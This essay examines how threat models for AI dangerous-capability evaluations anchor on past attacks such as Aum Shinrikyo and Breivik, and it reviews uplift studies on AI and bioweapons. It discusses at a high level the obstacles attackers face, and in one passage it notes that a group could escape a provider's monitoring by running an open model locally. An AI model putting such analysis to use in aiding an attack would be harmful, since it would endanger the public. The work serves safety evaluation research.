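# Anchoring of AI Threat Models on Past Attacks and Known Adversaries

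## Threat models, precedents and anchoring

Companies that build large AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. They cannot test for every misuse, so their staff and outside evaluators first have to decide which attackers and attacks matter. They often start with past attacks and with attackers already known to police and intelligence agencies. Past attacks are frequently the only hard evidence, but most happened before anyone had a capable AI system to help, so a test that copies them closely may miss what AI makes possible.

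A *threat model* is a stated account of who might cause harm, with what means, by what steps and on what scale. A *precedent* is a past attack, attempt or weapons programme that someone uses as evidence or as a pattern for a scenario.

### From threat model to safeguard

Suppose a developer worries about a *lone attacker*, meaning one person, or a very small group, acting without a state or large organisation. This person wants to grow a known virus and release it, and has some university biology but has never worked in a laboratory. On this account the main obstacle is *hands-on skill*: practical ability that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. (The literature calls it tacit knowledge.)

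The developer uses the threat model to design an *evaluation*, a test of what an AI system can do or can help a person do. For example, it might set novices some harmless laboratory tasks, give half of them the AI system and the other half only the internet, and compare the results. The gap between the groups measures *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of success, speed or scale when they add an AI system to the tools they already have. The developer then needs a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which it must bring in stronger safeguards. It might set the threshold where novices with the AI system do about as well as trained students. Such thresholds are part of a *safety framework*, a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. If the model reaches this one, the developer might block certain laboratory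 questions and protect the model's files more closely against theft.

In a similar cyber example, the imagined attacker is a criminal gang that wants to lock a company's files and demand a ransom. The gang has to work through an *attack chain*, the sequence of stages in a cyber attack from gathering information to achieving the final aim. Testers build a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network where they can try attacks safely, and count how many stages the AI system completes alone. The threshold might be completing the whole chain without human help, and the safeguard might be to reserve the strongest cyber functions for customers whose identity the developer has checked.

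Both examples are simplified, but they show how much a test's findings depend on the first step, defining the threat model. The biology test won't show how much the model helps a trained virologist, because its threat model describes a novice.

### Anchoring and availability

The psychology of judgement partly explains why people who write threat models might stay too close to the cases they know. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it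 gave 65, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman used the name *anchoring* for people's tendency to start from a value and adjust too little. In threat modelling, anchoring means that a starting case or value keeps a judgement closer to it than the evidence warrants. Staying near a past attack is sometimes right, because a past attack, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, carries a good deal of information. The experiments concerned guesses about quantities, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that people who design security tests behave similarly.

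They also found that people tend to overestimate the chance that every one of several likely steps will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. In both cases, people's estimates stay too close to the probability of a single step or event. If an attack needs seven steps and each works 90% of the time, the attack succeeds about 48% of the time. If seven independent routes lead to the same harm and each works only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is about 52%. An analyst who describes a single route in detail can therefore overestimate the chance that it works and underestimate the chance that any of the others does.

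*Availability* is the habit of judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Seeing an overturned car, for instance, makes traffic accidents seem more probable for a while. Availability affects which attack an analyst thinks of and how likely that kind of attack feels. Anchoring happens afterwards, when the analyst turns the remembered attack into a scenario but changes too little of it.

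The anthrax letters of October 2001 show how availability can affect officials' judgment. As Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026), the letters killed five people a few weeks after September 11 and contained phrases such as "Death to America". To the Bush administration, they seemed to show that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction inside the United States. Vice President Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher. The case that came most easily to mind had made one kind of attack feel imminent and suggested the wrong attacker.

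### One record, three schools

The record of past WMD terrorism is thin. In *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism*, Forest (2012) gave twelve examples of attacks, plots and discoveries from 1984 to 2008, starting with a cult that put salmonella on restaurant salad bars in Oregon to influence a local election. He also observed that only a handful of the hundreds of terrorist groups of the past century had used such weapons or tried to. A database used for the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, a study of what Covid-19 implied for bioterrorism, held 107 bioterrorist incidents at its latest update in 2017. The researchers thought this record was too limited to classify threats with, and added categories for possible future attacks.

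In 2011 Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who writes on biological weapons, identified three schools of thought among experts on terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Optimists think the risk is low, pessimists think it is high, and pragmatists fall in between. All three schools drew on the same limited set of cases. Koblentz treated them as ideal types because one person may argue like an optimist one year and a pragmatist another, and he named two scholars, Bruce Hoffman and Jessica Stern, who had changed camps.

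Assessments of the risk of attacks with weapons of mass destruction differ widely. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 29.2% on average, and 62% of them put it between 10% and 50%. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) dismissed such surveys as the expectations of "supposedly" informed people and relied instead on the record of the previous 25 years. Gary Ackerman and Michelle Jacome, writing for NDU Press (2018), took a middle position. They argued that true weapons of mass destruction were probably out of terrorists' reach in all but a few scenarios, but that changes in technology could alter that sharply. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that numerical models of nuclear terrorism also produced wildly different results, and they counted the lack of a detailed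 historical record among the difficulties. The absence of a nuclear attack in the decade after Lugar's survey does little to settle the disagreement, because that was the more likely outcome whether the true chance was 29% or 3%.

Koblentz argued that experts fall back on mental shortcuts when they run out of data. He sorted the resulting biases into those that lower estimates of risk, those that raise them, and those that degrade the debate itself. He considered the last group the most important. His psychology sources include work on hindsight, availability, representativeness (judging how likely something is by how well it fits a type), dread and the conjunction fallacy.

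Availability can raise estimates of an attack's likelihood after a recent attack with heavy news coverage, or lower them when nobody can recall an attack of that kind. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Koblentz and Bergen both cite, warned in a 1962 book about Pearl Harbor that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Hindsight also lowers estimates, because past surprises look predictable afterwards and people then expect fewer of them in future.

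Detail can also make a threat seem more likely, through the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a specific story as more likely than a general one that includes it. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes an experiment from the early 1980s in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher figures, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Threat scenarios are detailed almost by design, so anyone who writes them should worry about this error.

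### What a precedent fixes

A threat modeller who bases a scenario on a past attack may copy any or all of its attacker, means, path and scale. A scenario that changes one of these may still follow the past attack closely on the other three.

The **attacker** part of a threat model covers identity, training, resources and motive. A modeller who took the anthrax letters at face value would have imagined a foreign jihadist, while one who accepted the FBI's conclusion would have imagined a government scientist with access to secure laboratories, who would need very different help from an AI system.

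The **means** are the weapon and the tools. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, appears repeatedly in Bergen's history, in plots in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, but none of the plotters managed to deploy it. We would learn a lot about ricin from a test built on these plots, but very little about a contagious virus.

The **path** is the sequence of steps from intention to harm. Lessons about paths easily become too narrow. After September 11, as Yudkowsky points out, US regulators banned box-cutters from aircraft, which addressed only one detail of the path those attackers took.

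Past events can also mislead people about **scale**. Geographers who studied flood plains found that managers there treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about, and Yudkowsky generalises the point to other hazards. A primer on terrorism risk from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, cites a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008. The study found that larger and more experienced groups attacked more often, but their individual attacks were no deadlier. If that holds more widely, a group's size is a poor guide to the worst it could do in a single attack.

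### Evidence of likelihood, or pattern for a test

People use precedents for two purposes. One is to judge how likely an attack is. Analysts do this by grouping past attacks into a *reference class*, a set of comparable events whose rate they use to estimate the rate of an event with little or no record of its own. A small class supports only loose conclusions. Suppose, for illustration, that the 107 incidents in the bioterrorism database were all comparable attempts and that none of them caused mass casualties. By a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials), that record would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.8% per attempt. The calculation also assumes that the next attempt will resemble the earlier ones. Bergen reads the long run of failures as a sign that the barriers were very high, and then asks whether AI and synthetic biology will lower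 them, which can't be determined from the past failures.

The other purpose is to supply the pattern for a test, and a precedent used this way need not be likely to recur. A rare attack can make a good test if it calls for skills that many other attacks also need. A failed attack can be especially useful because it shows testers where the attackers got stuck. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had money and scientists but killed far fewer people than it hoped, and its case has served both as reassurance and as a list of obstacles that a better-equipped attacker might overcome. Confusing the two purposes leads to mistaken conclusions. If a model gives no useful help with a re-creation of one old attack, the developer has learned something about that attack, but not that attacks in general are unlikely.

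There are still good reasons to use precedents. Serious attacks are rare, so it would be wasteful to ignore the few that have happened. Testing takes money and specialists' time, and a recorded attack has steps that other people can check. Imagined scenarios, by contrast, are endless, and few can be ruled out entirely, according to RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017).

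Terrorists also tend to stay with easy, reliable methods, as Bergen notes. A gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with anthrax. Bergen also cites 2026 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, which found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not for weapons of mass destruction. This looks like a known group using a new tool for familiar kinds of attack, which is when precedents should work best.

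The main objection is that an *adaptive adversary*, an attacker who changes plans in response to defences and new tools, might choose a method precisely because defenders do not expect it. The Combating Terrorism Center primer fairly replies that this assumes attackers know what defenders expect, and that analysts who followed the argument to its conclusion would have to stop estimating probabilities altogether. But an attacker can surprise defenders without knowing what they expect. RAND observes that if the police had arrested the September 11 hijackers a week earlier, people might have dismissed the plan as far-fetched.

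It is disputed whether attention to the wrong precedents helped that plan succeed. Hoffman told Congress after the attacks that much American planning for mass-casualty terrorism had assumed germs or chemicals. In *CBRN Terrorism Obsession Prior to 9/11*, Stover (2011) expected to confirm that an obsession with such weapons had contributed to the failure. He reviewed academic research, government policy and intelligence priorities, and found concern but no obsession. This finding weakens the broad claim about obsession more than it weakens Hoffman's narrower remark about what the planning scenarios contained.

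One proposed remedy is *capability-first testing*, which means measuring what a system can do before deciding which attacker or attack it would serve. Whatever the method, three questions help to show how far a given test depends on the past:

- What did its designers take from the record?
- What did the test measure?
- What fell outside it?

In the biology example above, the designers assumed a lone novice working with a known virus. The test measured how much the AI system helped beginners with harmless laboratory tasks. It did not cover trained virologists, organised teams, new viruses, or anything an attacker must do after the laboratory work.

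## Aum Shinrikyo: one failed programme, two opposite lessons

In the early 1990s a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, tried to make biological and chemical weapons. Its nerve gas killed commuters on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. Some analysts take the case as evidence that terrorists will struggle to kill large numbers of people with germs, and others as a warning that a persistent group may succeed. More recently, writers on AI have used the case to suggest what a similar group could do with a capable AI system.

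### From a yoga studio to the Tokyo subway

Aum grew out of a yoga studio opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s by an acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara taught that the apocalypse was coming, and his inner circle gradually became violent. In 1988 they secretly disposed of the body of a follower who had drowned during a ritual. The next year they killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. After that, Asahara shifted from preparing to survive the apocalypse to trying to bring it about.

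He ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, a bacterial nerve poison. They used trucks to spray their product near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice. That autumn the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities. It began again in 1992 with the bacterium that causes anthrax, and the following year it sprayed the product from a truck and from the roof of one of its buildings. This attempt hurt no people either, though it may have harmed some birds and pets. Neighbours complained of the smell and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

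The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill the judges hearing a commercial dispute. Fox News' *Study* recounts that the judges survived, but the wind shifted and eight people died in a nearby apartment building. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains. About 6,000 people needed hospital treatment.

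Most accounts of the Tokyo attack put the number of deaths at 13. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12, citing a 2010 State Department report. More recent accounts often give 14 because they include a woman who died in March 2020, 25 years after the gas left her severely disabled.

### Questioning the cult's leaders

For years outsiders knew little about the biological programme. Japanese investigators had concentrated on gathering evidence for the sarin trials, and much of what others wrote was unreliable. In *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, Leitenberg (1999) called the subject "a case study in the serial propagation of misinformation".

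The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It draws on interviews with, and letters from, former leaders of the cult, some of whom had been sentenced to death. Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, began visiting the prisoners in 2008 and returned with a larger team in 2010. Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar who worked on the early stages of the project, believes nobody had previously questioned the key members in any detail about their biological work.

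The team worked under poor interview conditions, which it described in the second edition, published in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (2012). The prison limited each interview to an hour, and at first to 30 minutes, and did not allow recordings. Only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. The most important missing source was Seiichi Endo, the head of the biological programme. He did not want to talk, and the rules for condemned prisoners would have prevented it anyway. The team learned a great deal from Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, who had seen parts of both programmes. Its explanation of the biological failure therefore rests on the memories, some twenty years old, of people other than the man in charge.

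The researchers acknowledged that their understanding was incomplete and marked where witnesses contradicted each other. In the first edition, they thought the cult had produced a little sarin in its purpose-built factory. After more interviews, they concluded that all the sarin came from laboratory work and that the factory never reached production. Nakagawa told them that the cult would have managed mass production within a few more years.

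### Why the two programmes ended differently

Danzig attributed much of the difference to skill. He said when the study came out that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) adds that Endo was a virologist with little experience of bacteria. The cult's main chemist had a master's degree in chemistry, and he and his colleagues could buy suitable equipment on the open market.

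Bleek thinks the biological programme most likely failed because the cult never obtained a dangerous organism. He also calls the failure "over determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Even with a dangerous organism, the cult would still have had to grow it, avoid infecting its own members and spread it effectively, and he doubts that it could have solved these problems. The CNAS team likewise listed several possible faults in the first biological effort, from the starting material to the spraying, and could not tell which had mattered.

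Members had reason to suspect that their botulinum toxin didn't work. One of them slipped into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning, but they sprayed the material anyway. The cult's hierarchy may partly explain this. It let Asahara start projects quickly and fund them heavily, but as Danzig and colleagues point out, it also gave control to people who were badly placed to judge the science. Some of these leaders exaggerated their progress to please him.

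Secrecy also hindered the cult's weapons work. A small leadership group did most of it, which protected the secret but excluded almost everyone who might have had the skills they lacked. The CNAS team expects other groups to face the same dilemma. Police investigations were lax, but the cult still shut its programmes down for a while because it expected a raid, which set the work back further.

The remaining factor was time. According to the study's rule of thumb, people who make conventional bombs need days, chemists need weeks, biologists need months and nuclear terrorists need years. These figures are based on expert judgement, not measured cases, and Aum took far longer. They do help explain the effect of police pressure, since interruptions do more harm to a project that needs months of undisturbed trial and error than to one that needs weeks.

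### Reassurance and warning

William Rosenau, a terrorism researcher, drew the reassuring lesson ten years before the CNAS study. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) argued that if a group with so much money, motivation and dedicated staff could not cause mass casualties with biological weapons, doing so must be considerably harder than many people had claimed. Rosenau thought acquiring a dangerous strain and spreading it were both major obstacles. He also suggested that cults may be the groups least suited to such work, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere impairs scientific judgement.

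If Aum failed because biological weapons are hard to make and use, we should expect other groups to fail too. But if it failed because it was a cult, a calmer and better-run group might have done much better with the same resources, and Aum's failure is weaker evidence about other groups. Bleek thinks Aum's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of the task. Asahara, Aum's leader, concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

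Danzig and colleagues accept that biological weapons are harder to make than chemical ones, but they were more impressed that the cult persisted through accidents, failed attacks and some bizarre ideas, and eventually produced a weapon that killed people. They warned against taking comfort from the early failures. "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same," they wrote, in a passage quoted by Fox News. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded.

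However, the success in that argument came from chemical weapons. The cult turned to them partly as a substitute for its failed biological ones, and when it went back to botulinum toxin in 1993 it failed again, so persistence produced results only in the chemical programme. We can't tell whether a few more years would have rescued the biological work, because the police broke up the cult after the subway attack. I think the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one about Russian roulette, namely that a persistent group may switch to whichever weapon it can make.

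Some readers of the study went further than its findings allow. In *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (Security Debrief, 2011), Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation attributed the cult's failure to do much greater damage to luck and "strange internal dynamics". Bucci was right that "being hard and being impossible are a long way apart", but luck is a poor explanation because the biological programme had several independent reasons to fail.

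The subway attack also changed what governments prepared for. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, describes how American officials, who had never heard of the cult before March 1995, came to expect that future terrorism would be chemical or biological, indiscriminate and religious. In July 1995 the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator predicted that now that such an attack had happened, more would follow. A few scholars objected, including David Rapoport, who argued that conventional weapons should stay at the centre of security planning, but they had little influence. Reader thinks the new focus may well have led agencies to neglect hijackings and bombs. That claim is somewhat at odds with Stover's finding that before September 11 there was concern about chemical and biological weapons but no obsession.

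Terrorists did use chemical weapons again, as predicted, but the weapons were less lethal than officials had feared. Peter Bergen's article for the Combating Terrorism Center describes chlorine bombs in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 whose victims died from the blast, not the gas. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed a population larger than New York City's, but between 2015 and 2017 it made mustard gas only at low concentrations. These cases suggest that a bigger organisation doesn't necessarily make a better weapon, and that Aum's combination of money, trained chemists and years of lax policing was unusual.

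### Aum with an AI system

Two widely read works on the dangers of AI use the cult as an example. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, open their chapter on malicious use with the attack on the Tokyo subway. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argue that the risk of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, so if AI assistants multiplied that number, the risk would rise by the same factor.

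Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the inference more directly in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They describe Aum as a group with "limited expertise" that still killed 13 people with a chemical weapon, and conclude that similar groups with AI assistance "could achieve far more devastating results". They write that an AI system could give step-by-step guidance on designing lethal pathogens, finding materials and dispersing the result.

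This argument keeps the attacker from 1995 but changes the means and the scale. It moves from the cult's nerve gas to engineered pathogens and omits the cult's biological programme, which is the closer comparison and killed nobody. The phrase "limited expertise" is only partly fair, because the cult had a trained chemist, a doctor and a virologist, though none was an expert in growing bacteria.

An argument that leaves out Aum's failure can still reach the right conclusion. The failure could even strengthen the argument, since if a group failed for lack of knowledge, an AI system might help it succeed. That depends on whether AI could supply what Aum lacked.

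*Knowledge* is the easiest to supply. A competent adviser could probably have told the cult that its material was harmless and suggested why. Bergen reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation, questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. This is worrying, but it does not show whether anyone could have carried out what the answers described. Good advice also would not have helped the cult much if its leaders had ignored it, as they ignored the evidence from their own tank.

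Whether AI could supply *hands-on skill* is much more doubtful, and researchers dispute how far it can replace laboratory practice. Much of the "Aum with AI" argument depends on this, because Danzig considered this skill the main difference between the two programmes.

An AI system can't supply *a dangerous organism*. It could advise on how to get one, but the cult struggled here partly because it feared leaving a trail with legitimate suppliers, and better advice does not remove that risk. AI-designed organisms might eventually offer another way to get one. Bergen cites Stanford scientists who announced in August 2026 that their AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to people, which the scientists then made. He adds that such work is still highly complex and needs special laboratories.

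AI's greatest effect might be on the dilemma between secrecy and skill. Aum's leaders could have brought in a bacteriologist only by trusting one more person with the secret. An AI system would have let them consult something like an expert without recruiting anybody. This argument does not appear in the two works by Hendrycks and his co-authors, but it seems to me better than the appeal to the cult's limited expertise, because it addresses an obstacle that former members described. One weakness is that a group using a company's AI system leaves records with that company, which may notice the questions and report them. The group could avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers.

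AI would help less with *organisation*. A group might use it to plan, but it would not stop leaders from flattering Asahara, abandoning projects halfway or putting the wrong people in charge.

The programme faced several obstacles in a row, so the benefit from AI depends on how many of them it removes. Suppose a group must complete four independent steps and has a 20% chance of success at each. Its overall chance is 0.16%. If an AI system raises the chance at one step to 80%, the overall chance rises fourfold, but only to 0.64%. If it raises the chance at all four steps to 80%, the overall chance is 41%. "Far more devastating results" would therefore require help at nearly every point where Aum failed, including those that involve physical materials and practical skill.

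The same reasoning applies to the claim that risk grows in proportion to the number of skilled people. That claim holds only if newly skilled people are as likely as existing ones to want a catastrophe and to have the money, patience and equipment to attempt one. Risk grows more slowly than the number of skilled people if the newcomers are less determined or worse equipped on average, and faster if lack of skill is the only thing now holding back a group of people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that ability and motive rarely occur in the same person, and that AI could change this.

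The case for "Aum with AI" is stronger in chemistry, where the cult already had money, trained staff and a working laboratory method, but was struggling to produce on a larger scale. Help with scaling up might have been enough. But a pathogen, particularly one that spreads from person to person, could kill far more people than a gas. The only two biological agents that the cult seriously tried to obtain and spread, according to Bleek, were anthrax and botulinum toxin, neither of which spreads this way. Reader also mentions apparent attempts to acquire the Ebola virus, which does. The cult may therefore have wanted the kind of weapon that causes most concern in the AI literature, but its record provides little evidence of how hard one would be to make.

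### How much one failure tells us

A rough illustration shows how little we can learn about the odds from a single case. Suppose that every group like Aum has the same unknown chance of causing mass casualties with a biological weapon, and that before seeing any evidence we consider every value from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After one failed attempt, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)² that the true chance is below *p*. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from about 1% to 84%.

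The range is so wide that an analyst who thinks such groups succeed one time in fifty can cite Aum, and so can one who thinks they succeed half the time. The distribution's average is one in three, but nobody should use that as a forecast, because it comes mostly from the starting assumption. Someone who began with good reasons to think biological weapons are very difficult would end up with a much lower figure.

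Aum's biological attacks are closer to one failure repeated than to six independent trials. Danzig and colleagues record that the group used, or tried to use, biological agents against six targets, but the same few people carried out the attacks with the same poor methods, and probably with harmless material each time. Counting attacks instead of programmes would therefore make the interval too narrow, at 0.4% to 41%.

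The chemical programme succeeded in its one attempt, which, with the same prior, gives an interval from about 16% to 99%. That overlaps heavily with the interval for the biological programme. Success here has to mean killing anyone at all, since 13 or 14 deaths are well short of mass casualties. Counting outcomes therefore can't even establish that chemical weapons are easier to make than biological ones. We have good reason to believe they are from what former members and the researchers said about the work, such as who had which training and where the process went wrong.

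Before 1995, counterterrorism officials commonly believed that terrorists might want weapons of mass destruction as a bargaining chip but would not use them. The subway attack ended that belief, because a single success can refute a claim that something never happens. But the failure of Aum's biological programme is only one case, so it cannot show that mass-casualty bioterrorism is out of reach for groups outside government, let alone that it will stay out of reach as their tools improve.

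The obstacles Aum faced are the useful part of the case for people who design tests of AI systems. A test modelled on Aum would involve a hypothetical team that is wealthy and secretive, with some scientific training but no specialist in its chosen field. It would measure whether an AI system helps such a team recognise that its work is failing, correct the fault, and manage without an outside expert. Designers could run the test with harmless substitutes, but they would learn little about someone working alone without Aum's money, or about a group that set out to start a pandemic.

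## The 2011 Norway bomber and trials with novices

Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons is one of the main reasons people give for thinking that the need for hands-on skill still protects us from biological attack. Analysts who start from a different attacker can reach the opposite conclusion. On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist with no real scientific training, set off a large home-made bomb in Oslo and then shot dead dozens of people on the island of Utøya. He had made the explosives alone, using what he learned from the internet.

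### The argument from Norway

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, use Breivik's case to argue that hands-on skill is not the barrier that many safety assessments assume. In their June 2025 working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, they fault those assessments for assuming that building a biological weapon takes skills people can gain only through experience, and for relying on imperfect tests that overlook how much AI could help people, including those who are already skilled.

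Brent and McKelvey start from the definition of tacit, or hands-on, knowledge, which is no longer tacit once someone can put it into words. They then break skill into capabilities and ask whether an AI model could explain each one. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia writer's summary of their paper, describes how they apply this to Breivik. He had to obtain materials, make the components and put them together, and written instructions alone were not enough. He also had to choose between alternatives and work out what had gone wrong when a step failed, and he kept notes as he went. Brent and McKelvey devote a chapter to his efforts and assert that his chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

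They used this case, and earlier efforts to document how to construct viruses, to draw up a list of "elements of success", the things a person must manage to finish a technical project, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. A language model can describe these elements in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They concluded that models of that generation could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon, and that better tests may come too late.

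The dialogues tested whether the instructions were correct, but not whether a beginner could carry them out. For that, the argument relies on Breivik's case. He succeeded by working from written guidance, so others might too. The argument is weaker when it extends from chemistry to biology. The age of the models is only a minor weakness, because if models from 2024 gave correct instructions, later ones presumably can too.

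### From explosives to viruses

Breivik's bomb refutes the view that nobody can learn complex and dangerous laboratory work without a teacher. But Brent and McKelvey chose a man who had succeeded, and people who try something similar and give up rarely leave notes to study. He was also an extreme outlier. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Norway’s Anders Brevik*, written five days after the attacks, analysts counted more than 98,000 terrorist incidents since 1970, of which only 118 had killed more than 100 people. They found no precedent for a lone gunman killing as many people as he apparently had. He is therefore a poor guide to the average lone attacker, though perhaps a fair guide to the rare one determined enough to matter.

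Breivik also wrote about biological and chemical weapons in his 1,500-page manifesto. The analysts judged that he could credibly have pursued "low-end" attacks with such weapons, which would cause fear and disruption but not mass destruction. He used a bomb and guns, as terrorists usually do, and most of his victims died in the shooting, which required no chemistry. His case therefore shows success in chemistry but no attempt at biology, whereas Aum tried both and failed at biology.

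Feedback is probably a better basis than complexity for comparing the two. Someone who makes an explosive can find out fairly soon whether it works, but Aum's members repeatedly sprayed material that was probably harmless. People may find it easier to teach themselves a long process with clear feedback than a short one that can fail without their noticing.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes a fuller case against treating skill as a set of written tips. She argues that instructions always leave out part of what their writers know, and that users have to adapt them to local equipment, supplies and even water. Her example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took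 five years to produce it. The factory's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

This precedent is selective too, because the Soviet Union was producing weapons on an industrial scale, and a lone attacker with a contagious virus would not need a factory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies in effect that growing an agent is only the first stage of making a weapon, and that things go wrong at every later stage. It is debatable how many of those stages matter for a disease that spreads by itself.

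Part of the dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" covers. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separated three kinds:

- *Somatic* knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory of using a pipette. He expected AI to leave it largely untouched.
- *Weak* tacit knowledge consists of undocumented tweaks that people could put into words if they tried.
- *Communal* knowledge comes from combining several fields of expertise.

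Sandbrink thought AI assistants might make up for a lack of weak and communal tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey's argument is strongest for the weak kind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses "communal" differently, to mean knowledge that a team builds up by working together and tends to lose when it splits up. A model trained on text from many fields might supply communal knowledge in Sandbrink's sense but not in hers.

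AI developers have often tested models on knowledge that can be written down. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test with questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. Every model beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile of those with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. A high score shows that a model has know-how that experts could write down, but it doesn't show that someone reading the model's answers could use that know-how in a laboratory.

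### Attack plans on paper

The early trials with people tested planning. In 2023 Soice and colleagues asked small groups of students without scientific training to plan a biological attack using chatbots. The researchers reported alarming results but had no comparison group, so nobody could tell what the students would have found with a search engine.

RAND's red-team study, in which participants posed as attackers, added a comparison group (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), the researchers recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models, and randomly gave their teams either a language model and the internet or the internet alone. Each team planned an attack, and the researchers scored the plans. Teams with a language model did not score significantly higher.

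RAND had introduced this research by claiming that some past attacks failed because the attackers lacked knowledge, and that AI might fill the gap. The study therefore based the attackers' assumed weakness on past attacks, and a small group of plotters is also a familiar kind of attacker. The AI tools were new, though Peppin and colleagues list the models as unspecified, which makes the result hard to compare with later ones. The study measured the quality of written plans and left out everything an attacker would have to do afterwards. It also had less statistical power than its 45 participants suggest, because they wrote the plans in teams. Mouton and his co-authors presented their findings as exploratory and did not rule out that better models would help attackers.

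OpenAI tested GPT-4 in a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and again found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full details.

Peppin and colleagues concluded from this literature that current language models did not pose an immediate biological risk. They also thought the literature was poor. The samples were small, the methods were often opaque, and three of the four studies they compared had involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Above all, the studies dealt with access to information, an early stage in the chain from intention to release. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected this stage to the later ones, and they asked for analysis of the whole chain, including materials, specialist skills and laboratories.

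Their criticism of the methods is persuasive, but it weakens their reassuring conclusion, because studies too small and too narrow to demonstrate a risk cannot rule it out either.

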